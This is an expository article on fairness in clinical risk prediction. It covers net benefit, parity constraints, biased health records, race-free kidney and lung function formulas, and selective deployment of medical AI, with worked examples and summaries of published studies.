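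A model is only worth using if it does better than treating everyone and better than treating no one, since neither policy needs a model. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) therefore subtracts the net benefit of the better policy from the model's net benefit. The study trained a system called CE-Agent at each of 33 hospitals and tested it at the other 32. At thresholds from 5% to 10%, the average result was better than both policies, whichever hospital had supplied the training data.

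The three positions can also be applied to net benefit, which is closer to welfare than accuracy is. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes measuring net benefit in each group before and after a hospital introduces a model, and trying to raise it in the group where it is lowest, which is maximin applied to net benefit. This need not lower the total net benefit, because a developer can use whichever model works best for each group. But when a clinic cannot treat everyone above the ideal threshold, it has to raise the threshold for some patients, and keeping it closer to the ideal for the worst-served group may lower the total.

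A comparison of net benefit between groups has to account for how common the disease is in each. A perfect model's net benefit equals the share of people who have the disease, so it is 20 per 1,000 in a group where 2% have it and 10 per 1,000 in a group where 1% do. Without an adjustment, the second group would look worse served even if the model missed nobody.

### What parity did to net benefit

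In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues tested fairness methods on a real treatment decision. They used American insurance claims to predict which people aged 40 to 75 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The researchers used risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, where the intermediate and high-risk categories begin in American guidelines.

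They assumed that a statin cuts anyone's risk by 27.5%, so a person at 20% risk gains 5.5 percentage points and a person at 7.5% gains about 2. Setting the threshold at 7.5% therefore implies that taking the drug is about as bad as a 2-point increase in risk. Their version of net benefit simplifies to:

net benefit = share treated × 0.275 × (risk of those treated, without the drug − threshold)

Suppose a model selects 40% of people for treatment, and 12.5% of those selected would have a heart attack or stroke without the drug. At the 7.5% threshold, the net benefit is the same as using a drug with no drawbacks to prevent 5.5 heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 people.

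With ordinary training, sensitivity and the false alarm rate were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common heart attacks and strokes were in each group. As the weight λ on a penalty for violating equalized odds increased, these differences shrank towards zero and AUROC fell steadily in every group.

Net benefit did not fall in proportion to AUROC. The ordinary model overestimated risk somewhat in every group, and a light penalty (λ of 0.01 or 0.0562) happened to reduce this error, so net benefit barely changed. At the 20% threshold it may even have risen. A heavy penalty (λ of 1.78 or 10) clearly lowered net benefit in every group, although AUROC was only modestly lower. The scores bunched around the average, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk patients.

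Most of the harm therefore came from poor calibration, which a hospital can correct. When the researchers moved each group's threshold to the score at which 7.5% of patients actually went on to have a heart attack or stroke, they recovered most of the lost net benefit. But the new thresholds brought back the differences in error rates that the penalty had removed, so hospitals had to choose between the net benefit and equal error rates.

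The researchers also tried separate models for each group, penalties on differences in AUROC or loss, and robust optimisation. They defined groups by sex, race and ethnicity, or conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Once they had corrected the thresholds, none of these methods gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone. This is better evidence for the Pareto objection than a fall in AUROC, though it comes from one database and one disease.

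It also depends on the assumptions that clinics can treat everyone above the threshold, that patients at the same risk benefit equally whatever their group, and that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group. A model can also be well calibrated and still serve a group badly. If it gives everyone in a group the group's average risk, it is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor cannot use it to decide which of them to treat.

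### When the records are wrong

The assumption about records often fails. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an American algorithm that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

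Because Black patients' care cost less, predicting costs accurately was a poor way to predict illness. A developer who checked the algorithm only against spending could have found it accurate for both groups. By the same reasoning, a parity constraint could improve care even if it lowers a model's measured accuracy against a biased record.

Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000 have kidney disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in group 1 but only 50 in group 2, and the people they missed have the same symptoms and test results as those they diagnosed. In both groups, the 50 people a model ranks highest include 46 with the disease, and the next 50 include 34. Doctors act when the predicted risk is at least 40%. In group 1, the model learns from the records that the risks in these two sets are 92% and 68%, so it flags everyone in both. In group 2, the records show only half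 the cases, so the model learns risks of 46% and 34% and flags only the first set.

According to the records, sensitivity is 80% in group 1 and 46% in group 2. A developer can equalise sensitivity by also flagging the second set in group 2.

| Model, group 2 only | People flagged | Errors according to the records | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| Equal opportunity | 100 | 70 | 40 |

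The constraint removes a net 18 errors, although it appears to add 16. It finds 34 more people with kidney disease and causes 16 more false alarms.

This defence of parity works only if the records miss cases in group 2. If the disease were half as common there, the records would look the same, but the 16 extra errors would be real. Testing a random sample of people from group 2 could show which is true, but studying the records more closely could not. The defence also requires the undiagnosed patients to resemble the diagnosed ones. If doctors missed them because the disease appears differently in them, a model trained on diagnosed patients will probably miss them too.

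Group 1's records are accurate in this example, so if the developer equalised sensitivity by flagging fewer people in group 1, the extra missed cases would be real. The penalised models got worse for every group, so their decline cannot be dismissed as an effect of biased records unless the records were wrong for every group. Biased records can also make parity harmful, as the unreliable labels on older patients' chest X-rays could have done.

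A developer who knows a record is biased can usually do better than impose parity. In the kidney example, halving the threshold for group 2 would flag the same people, and testing more of them would correct the data. Pfohl and colleagues recommend finding out how the error arises, then judging the model against an outcome that the records capture equally well for everyone.

### Fair algorithms and fair results

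Hospitals therefore need to ask separately whether an algorithm is fair on past data and whether using it would make patients' health more equal. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, include both questions in procedures for American health systems, which they developed with clinicians, managers, engineers and lawyers. The procedures allow for all four combinations of answers.

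| | Using the system advances health equity | Using the system fails to advance health equity |
|---|---|---|
| Fair on past data | It works well for a disadvantaged group and improves that group's health | It works equally well for everyone, but clinics use it in a harmful way or cannot act on its results |
| Unfair on past data | It looks inaccurate for a disadvantaged group because the records are wrong, but it helps that group in practice | It works badly for a disadvantaged group and widens the gap |

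Kim and colleagues' example of a fair algorithm with a worse result is a system that predicted which patients would miss appointments. The plan was to double-book those most likely not to come, which would have worsened health inequities. A good algorithm can also fail when the clinics that serve disadvantaged patients have too few staff to follow up on its warnings.

Unfair algorithms can help when a condition is underdiagnosed or overdiagnosed. The kidney example is a case of underdiagnosis, and Kim and colleagues also mention mental illness and peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries in the legs. Overdiagnosis can happen when staff are too quick to record a behavioural emergency in patients from some groups, which can lead to physical restraint. A model trained on those records may look unfair, but a hospital could use it to offer support early and so reduce emergencies in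 every group.

The developer of a bad model can always claim that the records are at fault. Kim and colleagues say that the only way to learn the system's effect on equity is to use it on current patients and properly examine everyone it identifies as high-risk. The table does not show how common each combination is. The team tested the procedures on a single algorithm, which one of the participating institutions had built to detect sepsis in children.

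### What doctors do with the same advice

An algorithm that is equally accurate for every group can still help doctors more with some patients than with others. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, along with trainees and other physicians, from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. The doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and could add it to their list, make it their leading diagnosis, or ignore it.

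On the eight diseases that made up most of the test, the system was right for 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin. The table shows the doctors' accuracy on the same diseases. In the lower two rows, an answer counts as correct if the right disease was anywhere on the list, even as a suggestion that the doctor accepted.

| Doctors and measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
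| Dermatologists, leading diagnosis | 27% | 36% |
| Primary care doctors, leading diagnosis | 13% | 22% |
| Dermatologists, any listed diagnosis | 37% | 60% |
| Primary care doctors, any listed diagnosis | 17% | 47% |

Without AI help, primary care doctors and dermatologists were both less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI widened that gap by five percentage points for primary care doctors, but there was no statistically significant widening for dermatologists. The published figures imply that, with the AI, primary care doctors' leading diagnosis was right about three to six points more often on dark skin and eight to eleven points more often on light skin. Withholding the system to keep the gap smaller would therefore have levelled down, leaving these doctors less accurate on both.

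Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so cannot judge the AI's suggestions as well. Two thirds of the primary care doctors said they had not had enough training in diagnosing patients of colour, compared with a third of the dermatologists. Before they saw any AI advice, the primary care doctors who treated mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Training the doctors might address this, but changing the algorithm to meet a parity constraint would not have, because the algorithm was already equally accurate on light and dark skin.

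Moving the option to adopt the AI's suggestion as the leading diagnosis from the top of the list of buttons to the bottom lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points for dermatologists with AI help and by 7 points for primary care doctors. Experiments that test only the model cannot detect effects like this. This experiment also has limits, because the doctors saw one photograph at a time, could not ask the patient anything and did not treat anyone.

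### How payment can turn better accuracy into worse care

Doctors also decide which patients to use a system for, and money can influence that decision. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, use a mathematical model to show how a rule requiring equal accuracy could harm both groups of patients, including the disadvantaged group. Their model has one company, one doctor and two groups of patients, and it rests on these assumptions:

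- Each patient needs one of two treatments, and the doctor starts with an opinion about which is right. The doctor is equally likely to have any level of confidence, in both groups.
- The groups differ in that improving the AI's accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, which is no larger than the other.
- The company chooses how accurate to make the AI for each group, and earns a fee each time the doctor uses it.
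- The doctor knows how accurate the AI is. Each use costs the patient something, such as a payment or discomfort, and brings the doctor a reward, such as an insurance payment.
- The doctor cares about the patient's health but also about the reward.
- The doctor may be liable after following wrong advice about a disadvantaged patient, but only if the AI is less accurate for that group.

Suppose there is no liability, the groups are the same size, and the right treatment is worth 100 points to a patient. Each use of the AI takes 10 points away from the patient, and the doctor values the reward at 8 points. The AI is good for the patient only if it raises the chance of the right treatment by more than 10 percentage points, but the doctor will use it whenever it raises that chance by more than 2. With a fee of 21 and development costs three times as high for the disadvantaged group, the company's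 most profitable choices are as follows.

| Design | Patients | AI accuracy | Share for whom the doctor uses AI | Total effect per 100 patients (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Advantaged | 71% | 38% | +57 |
| Unequal | Disadvantaged | 57% | 10% | −55 |
| Equal by law | Both groups | 60.5% | 17% | −64 |

The rule makes the AI more accurate for disadvantaged patients, and each use does them less harm on average. But the doctor now uses it for 17% of them instead of 10%, and most of the extra uses do more harm than good. Advantaged patients lose because the AI performs much worse for them.

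If there is no liability, the rule can harm disadvantaged patients only when the AI was already doing them more harm than good, as it was here. If its fee were 30 instead of 21, the company would build a better system, with 60% accuracy for disadvantaged patients. The rule would then raise that to 65% and make these patients better off, though advantaged patients would still be worse off.

Liability makes the harm possible with better systems too. It discourages the doctor from using an unequal AI for disadvantaged patients, which can offset the incentive from the reward. Equal accuracy removes the liability but leaves the reward in place. Luan and colleagues also find that, for some fees, raising liability first reduces the use of AI for disadvantaged patients and later increases it. At low levels the doctor avoids the risk by using the AI less for these patients, while at higher levels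 the company invests more in accuracy for them so that the doctor will use it again.

The model shows that such harm could happen if doctors profit from each use and know exactly how accurate the system is, but none of this is evidence that it has happened. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, the doctors were not told the system's accuracy and had to judge it from the cases they saw. The model also suggests a remedy that does not involve changing the AI's accuracy, which is to pay doctors nothing extra for using it. They would then have no reason to overuse it, and a rule that made it more accurate for disadvantaged patients could not make those patients worse off.

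## Taking race out of clinical formulas

Parity constraints apply to a model's results. A different kind of constraint applies to its inputs, and requires a formula to ignore which group a patient belongs to:

estimate(test results, group 1) = estimate(test results, group 2)

This constraint has already changed routine care. American doctors long used race-adjusted formulas to estimate kidney function, lung function or the risk of heart disease. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such formulas.

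### Why leaving out the group can hurt both groups

In an invented example, people in group 2 are more likely to have a disease than people in group 1 with the same test result. Each group has 1,000 people with a low test result and 1,000 with a high one, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is at least 10%.

| Test result | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Estimate without group |
|---|---|---|---|
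| Low | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| High | 8% | 16% | 12% |

A formula that includes group leads doctors to treat everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1. If group is removed, the formula estimates the average risk across both groups, which is too high for group 1 and too low for group 2. Doctors then treat everyone with a high result, including 1,000 people in group 1 whose risk is too low to justify treatment. They don't treat the 1,000 people in group 2 with a low result, who would have benefited. Net benefit falls from 0 to about −22 in group 1 and from about 89 to 67 in group 2, so both groups are worse off.

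The loss falls mainly on group 2 if it is a minority, because the average is then closer to group 1's risk. If group 2 made up a fifth of the population, the estimates would be 5.6% and 9.6%, and doctors would treat nobody. Group 2 would lose all of its 89, while group 1 would lose nothing.

The economist Charles Manski turned this into a general argument against race-free formulas. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, assumes that doctors want the best expected result for each patient. For two treatments, A and B, the argument comes down to an inequality:

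average over groups of max(A, B) ≥ max(average of A, average of B)

A doctor who knows patients' groups can give each group the treatment that is better for it, while a doctor who doesn't must choose one treatment for everybody. Knowing the group can never make the expected result worse, because the doctor could still treat everyone the same. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, also calculate the gain as the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average benefit from the change, so it is zero if no treatment changes.

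Manski concludes that race-free formulas would harm patients of all races, which is slightly stronger than what he proves. Among people with the same test results, removing race from the formula harms only those whose treatment changes, so it harms every race only if each race includes some of those people, as in the example with equal groups.

Manski also answers four common objections:

- Critics say that race is a social category and not a biological one. Manski replies that a predictor only has to predict. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of the risk comes from shared genes and how much from a shared environment.
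- Some want proof that race causes the illness, but prediction needs only a statistical association.
- Others fear that using race will make health inequities worse. Manski thinks this fear is unfounded if doctors choose what is best for each patient.
- Many people find the practice offensive. Manski considers this understandable, given American history, but knows of no research on how many patients feel this way or whether they would accept it for a large enough health benefit.

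Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani add an earlier period in which society can pay for prevention, including policies against discrimination. Prevention may lower patients' risks before they see a doctor, but the doctor still does best by using all the available information.

They also describe patients who care about what others receive. One such patient would do better on treatment A but would rather both patients got B than be the only one to get A, which amounts to accepting levelling down. They ask both sides of the debate to state their goals clearly, because someone who wants equal treatment for its own sake disagrees with Manski about the goal, not the mathematics.

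The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true risks, that the records measure the illness correctly, and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's. Most replies to Manski deny one of these assumptions.

### How small the gain can be

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) accept that race improves predictions but question how much this helps patients. They took three formulas that American doctors use and averaged each one's estimates across races to make a race-free version. They count the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease, before subtracting the costs, as one unit.

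| Decision | People with the same recommendation either way | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The race-free estimates were badly miscalibrated. For example, they underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease. But most people were far enough from the threshold that their recommendation stayed the same. Those whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where the benefits of treatment barely exceed its downsides. With a threshold of 7.5%, someone at 8% risk gets a net benefit of only half a percentage point from a statin. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from any of the three formulas. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes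 Screening* (2023) found that race-free diabetes estimates were also poorly calibrated, but that people who got the wrong recommendation lost relatively little.

The result changes when statins are scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could have them, the threshold would rise to about 12%, and using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, on top of 533. A person just below that threshold would benefit a good deal from the drug, so a wrong estimate would do much more harm.

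These figures may overstate the value of including race. Coots and colleagues assumed that the formulas with race were accurate, and their race-free versions could not use other information to compensate for leaving race out, as a newly trained formula might.

*Predictably unequal* also argues that using race to help patients decide whether to take a statin differs ethically from using it to decide who gets a donor organ, where everyone wants to be selected. The kidney formula affected both kinds of decision.

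### Kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An estimate below 60 can lead to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same measured GFR, so the standard American formula raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%.

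In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider this. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force worked for ten months and recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new formula, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation. The recommendation rested mainly on *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021), which fitted the formula to data from 8,254 people, 31.5% of them Black, and tested it on 4,050 others, 579 of them Black. In the table, a plus sign means that the formula made kidneys look healthier than they were.

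| Formula based on creatinine | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| Old formula, race adjustment deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| New formula, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

Some hospitals had already deleted the race adjustment, which left a large error for Black patients. The new formula spreads the error across both groups. Compared with the race-adjusted formula, it leaves Black patients' errors about as large and makes other patients' errors larger, like the cap in the screening example. The two groups' errors are nearly equal in size, at 3.6 and 3.9, which might seem fair. But they run in opposite directions, which more than doubles the difference between the estimates for a Black patient and another patient with equally healthy kidneys. Changing the share of Black participants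 in the data changed both errors but not the difference between them.

All three formulas were still accurate enough for many purposes, with 85% to 90% of estimates within 30% of the measured value in both groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled six studies and found that estimates from the race-free equations based on creatinine alone were within 30% of the measured value for 82.6% of Black participants and 87.2% of others.

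Whether a lower estimate helps a patient depends on the decision:

- **Diagnosis.** Inker and colleagues projected that the new formula would diagnose more Black Americans with chronic kidney disease, and similar or smaller numbers of others. Black patients could get treatment earlier, but some would get a diagnosis they did not need. Doctors could miss the disease in other patients.
- **Drugs.** Some medicines are unsafe when kidney function is low. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that the race adjustment had narrowed the racial gap in use of metformin, a diabetes drug, because more Black patients qualified for it. Others have warned that removing the adjustment could reduce Black patients' chemotherapy doses. For patients who are not Black, the higher estimates carry the opposite risk of too much of a drug.
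- **Transplants.** American patients who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated GFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's creatinine would have given anybody else an estimate of 18, the old formula gave about 21, and the wait could not begin. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. In 2023, the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had held back.

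The test data provide little evidence about the size of the error near the transplant threshold, because only 14 of the Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

A better blood test avoids much of the trade-off. Inker and colleagues also fitted a race-free formula that used creatinine and another substance, cystatin C. More than 90% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups, and the difference between the groups was smaller than with the new creatinine formula. By that standard, it levelled up, because it was more accurate for both groups than the old creatinine formula with race. However, laboratories did not yet measure cystatin C widely.

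### Lung function

In spirometry, a common lung test, a patient breathes out hard into a machine, and doctors compare the result with the normal value for a person of that age, sex and height. Equations published in 2012 also adjusted for race. They set lower normal values for Black people, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient than in a white one. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations instead, which are in effect a weighted average across racial groups.

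Madhusoodanan's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* describes research that applied both the race-based and race-free equations to data from more than 350,000 people. The researchers also projected the effects of switching the whole United States to the race-free equations.

| Result of the switch | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of impairment without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
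| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Adults whose lung results would rule out firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job. The Department of Veterans Affairs has also questioned the study's estimates and expects a smaller effect.

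The equations predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, with AUROC differing by roughly 0.01 at most. Race added almost no predictive information, so Manski's argument has little force here. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that poor lung function has similar implications for mortality regardless of race. One possible reason is that the old equations were based on supposedly healthy people, some of whom already had damaged lungs. If such damage was more common among Black participants, the adjustment counted it as normal.

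About 12.5 million of the 249 million people in the projection, or 5%, would get a different impairment finding. Coots and colleagues found that recommendations changed for a similar share of people, but the consequences here are larger because nobody set these thresholds at the point where a patient would be indifferent. A veteran who crosses a payment threshold could gain or lose about $2,000 or more a year.

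The switch can also help some Black people and harm others. The same lower reading could get a Black veteran a bigger payment and keep a Black applicant from getting a firefighting job. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients, which could spare some of them complications and deny others a cure. Judging whether Black patients are better off would require adding up all these effects, but the projection counts only how many people each one affects.

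### Cancer that comes back

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested formulas with and without race on 4,230 Californians who had had surgery for bowel cancer. Doctors can use such formulas to decide who needs close follow-up. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of the other groups. The researchers used a threshold of 5%, which treats a missed recurrence as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test. In each pair of figures below, the formula without race comes first, and net benefit is a percentage of the highest possible value.

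| Group | Recurrences missed | False alarm rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7 / 67.5 |

Adding race shifted the risk estimates as the invented example suggests. With race included, the formula flagged more patients in the groups where recurrence was more common, which found more of their recurrences but caused more false alarms. It flagged fewer white patients, so it missed more of their recurrences but caused fewer false alarms. The estimates for Black patients also became much better calibrated. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can make a formula less accurate for minority groups.

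The net benefit figures are less clear, because they were higher without race for white and Black patients but higher with race for the other two groups. For Hispanic patients, close follow-up for all scored 67.5, better than either formula. These results do not refute Manski's proof, which assumes that doctors know the true risks, because Khor and colleagues had to estimate them. In the Asian group, where about 60 people had a recurrence, the large fall in missed cases amounts to about five patients.

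Khor and colleagues also measured racial bias as the difference between the best- and worst-served groups. Adding race reduced this difference in AUROC from 0.073 to 0.047, which they count as an improvement. But AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients, who had the highest figure, and from 0.72 to 0.71 for Hispanic and Asian patients, while staying at 0.76 for white patients. No group's AUROC improved, though these changes are well within the margin of error.

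### Replies to the argument for using race

Critics of race-based formulas often say that race is a crude proxy for whatever affects health. The kidney formula's race adjustment, for example, was based on an association found in the United States and made estimates less accurate in a British study. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* compared estimates with measured GFR in 266 Black people. With the adjustment, the formula overestimated GFR by a median of 20 points, and 56% of estimates were within 30% of the true value. Without it, the median overestimate was 7 points, and 77% were within 30%.

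Manski can answer that this adjustment failed the test of predictive power, so British doctors had no reason to use it. Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that medicine will need race only until it can measure what race stands in for, such as exposure to pollution. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, want to start now, with tools that consider social and environmental factors, including structural racism. Cystatin C shows that a better measurement can largely replace race. But in the diabetes study, the race-free estimates remained miscalibrated even after the researchers added family history and other factors.

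Another reply is that past outcomes reflect unequal care. Coots and colleagues accept that if a recorded difference in risk comes from unequal diagnosis, as in the earlier kidney disease example, including race in the formula may make the bias worse. Critics raise a similar worry about FRAX, a formula that predicts the risk of broken bones. It has separate American versions for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian patients, and it predicts a lower risk for Black patients, who may then get less treatment for weak bones. Its defenders reply that accurate predictions helped reveal that Black patients were undertreated even at the same risk.

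Bad records can also be a reason to include race, when the errors are in a predictor. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines family history as a predictor of bowel cancer. If doctors record Black patients' family histories less reliably, a blank entry is weaker evidence of no family history for them than for white patients, and a formula that includes race can allow for this. An error in the outcome may instead favour leaving race out.

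*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, published in August 2026, is more cautious about including race. It compared models that did and did not use race to predict admission for emergency patients, and warns that including race could lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission. It suggests that developers may do better to use race to check a model for unfairness than to make predictions.

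The delays to kidney transplants are a third objection, and they violate one of the assumptions in Manski's proof, because when organs are scarce, moving one patient up the list moves another down. Accuracy still matters, since the old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by more than other patients'. But the new formula errs the other way, and could let a Black patient join the list before another patient with the same kidney function. A prioritarian might accept this, because Black Americans already suffer a disproportionate share of kidney failure. Manski would presumably prefer a more accurate formula to an error in either direction.

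Some critics object to using race even where it improves predictions, because of the social harm. Jones, one of the critics who spoke to The EDU Ledger, said that when doctors use race they give people a precedent for thinking that it is real, which encourages its use elsewhere in society. Nobody in this debate has measured that harm, but the results of Coots and colleagues suggest how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit of using race. For statins, the benefit is about 2 units per 10,000 people, so even a modest harm could outweigh it. When treatment is scarce, the benefit to Black patients, whom critics most want to protect, may be 40 times as large.

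### Where the change stands

*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that American health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging nationwide use of race-free estimates in decisions about medicines.

The switch to race-neutral lung function equations depends on individual institutions. Mass General Brigham reports that its hospitals and those of the University of California, San Francisco have switched. It also describes a 2025 article that calls for remedies for workers whose payments the old equations may have reduced. Madhusoodanan points out that professional societies cannot enforce their recommendations and that some clinics cannot afford new machines.

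Researchers also continue to find drawbacks to removing race. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, published in December 2025, found that a formula without race overestimated the risk of advanced breast cancer in some groups and underestimated it in others. A formula that included race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed the disease, but fewer of the Asian and white women who did.

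Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, argue that because every reference equation for lung function has limits, their field should re-evaluate decisions that depend on a single threshold. For a patient near the threshold, a doctor could repeat the test or order a more accurate one before deciding, as doctors can already do for kidney function by measuring cystatin C.

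## Withholding a system until it works for everyone

A race-free formula ignores a patient's group, but a hospital can also do the opposite and use a system only for the groups it serves well. This choice is most pressing when a system harms one group. Suppose instead that the system in the screening example raises sensitivity in group 1 from 70% to 90%, as before, but lowers it in group 2 from 65% to 55% because doctors sometimes accept its wrong answers over their own correct ones.

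*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) describes three ways to deploy a system. Under delayed deployment, nobody gets the system until it works well for every group. Under expedited deployment, everybody gets it once it works well for most patients. Under selective deployment, the developer releases it for the groups it serves well and withholds it from the others, who continue to get ordinary care.

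| Option | Sensitivity, group 1 / group 2 | Missed cancers, group 1 / group 2 | Missed cancers, total | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 70% / 65% | 300 / 350 | 650 | 5 |
| Expedited | 90% / 55% | 100 / 450 | 550 | 35 |
| Selective | 90% / 65% | 100 / 350 | 450 | 25 |

Selective deployment Pareto-dominates the other two options. Compared with delay, it finds 200 more cancers in group 1 and leaves group 2's results unchanged. Compared with expedited deployment, it finds 100 more in group 2 and leaves group 1's results unchanged. But the gap between the groups is five times as large as under delay.

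A prioritarian will prefer selective deployment however much extra weight group 2 gets, because group 2 does no worse than under delay. The pluralist's formula is average sensitivity minus c times the gap between the groups. Under it, delay scores higher only if c is above 0.5, which would make the pluralist one of Parfit's Strong Egalitarians. Anyone else who favours delay has to appeal to something the table leaves out, such as how exclusion affects people or changes the developer's behaviour.

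Selective deployment is a mistake if the system would help the excluded group. The original version reached 75% in group 2, so keeping it from that group would have left 100 more cancers undetected. The gap between groups doesn't show whether the system helps, so a hospital needs to compare each group's results with the care that group would otherwise get. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of AI in hospitals, reports that KATE, which sorts patients by urgency, was accurate for 78.5% of adults and 67.1% of children. Before withholding it from children, a hospital would need to know how often its staff sort children correctly without it.

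A fixed minimum standard can also leave patients worse off. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, proposes that hospitals set a minimum for every group in advance and block any system that falls short for any group. None of the studies it covered had set such a minimum. If the minimum were 80% sensitivity, the original screening system would be blocked for falling short in group 2, and that group's patients would go back to doctors who find only 65% of cancers. The system would pass a minimum based on the doctors' results.

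### A breast cancer model for women and a skin app for everyone

Vandersluis and Savulescu start with a case they expect few people to find troubling. For every 100 women with breast cancer, one man has it. Men tend to be diagnosed later and are 35% more likely to die of the disease. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used the records of almost a million women to build a model that predicts how patients will fare with different treatments. They left men out and released the model only for women.

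Vandersluis and Savulescu think it was right to release the model for women only. It could help a large number of women immediately, and men were no worse off than before. Because there was very little data on men, including them could have led to unsuitable treatment for them and less accurate predictions for women. Holding the model back would have denied women a large benefit for the sake of equality with a much smaller group.

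Their harder case is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. About 30 light-skinned Americans get it for every dark-skinned one, but dark-skinned patients are diagnosed later and have worse outcomes. In 2020, scientists at Google described an algorithm that diagnosed skin conditions about as well as dermatologists and better than a general practitioner or nurse. The darkest type of skin appeared in only 46 of its 16,530 training samples and one of the 4,146 samples used to check it. The algorithm covered 26 conditions, so for many of them its training data had no examples on the darkest skin.

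In 2021, Google released DermAssist, an app based on the algorithm, to people of all skin tones in Europe. The company said it had gathered more data first. Vandersluis and Savulescu found no public information about how the app performed in use, so they asked what Google should have done if the app helped light-skinned patients but harmed dark-skinned ones.

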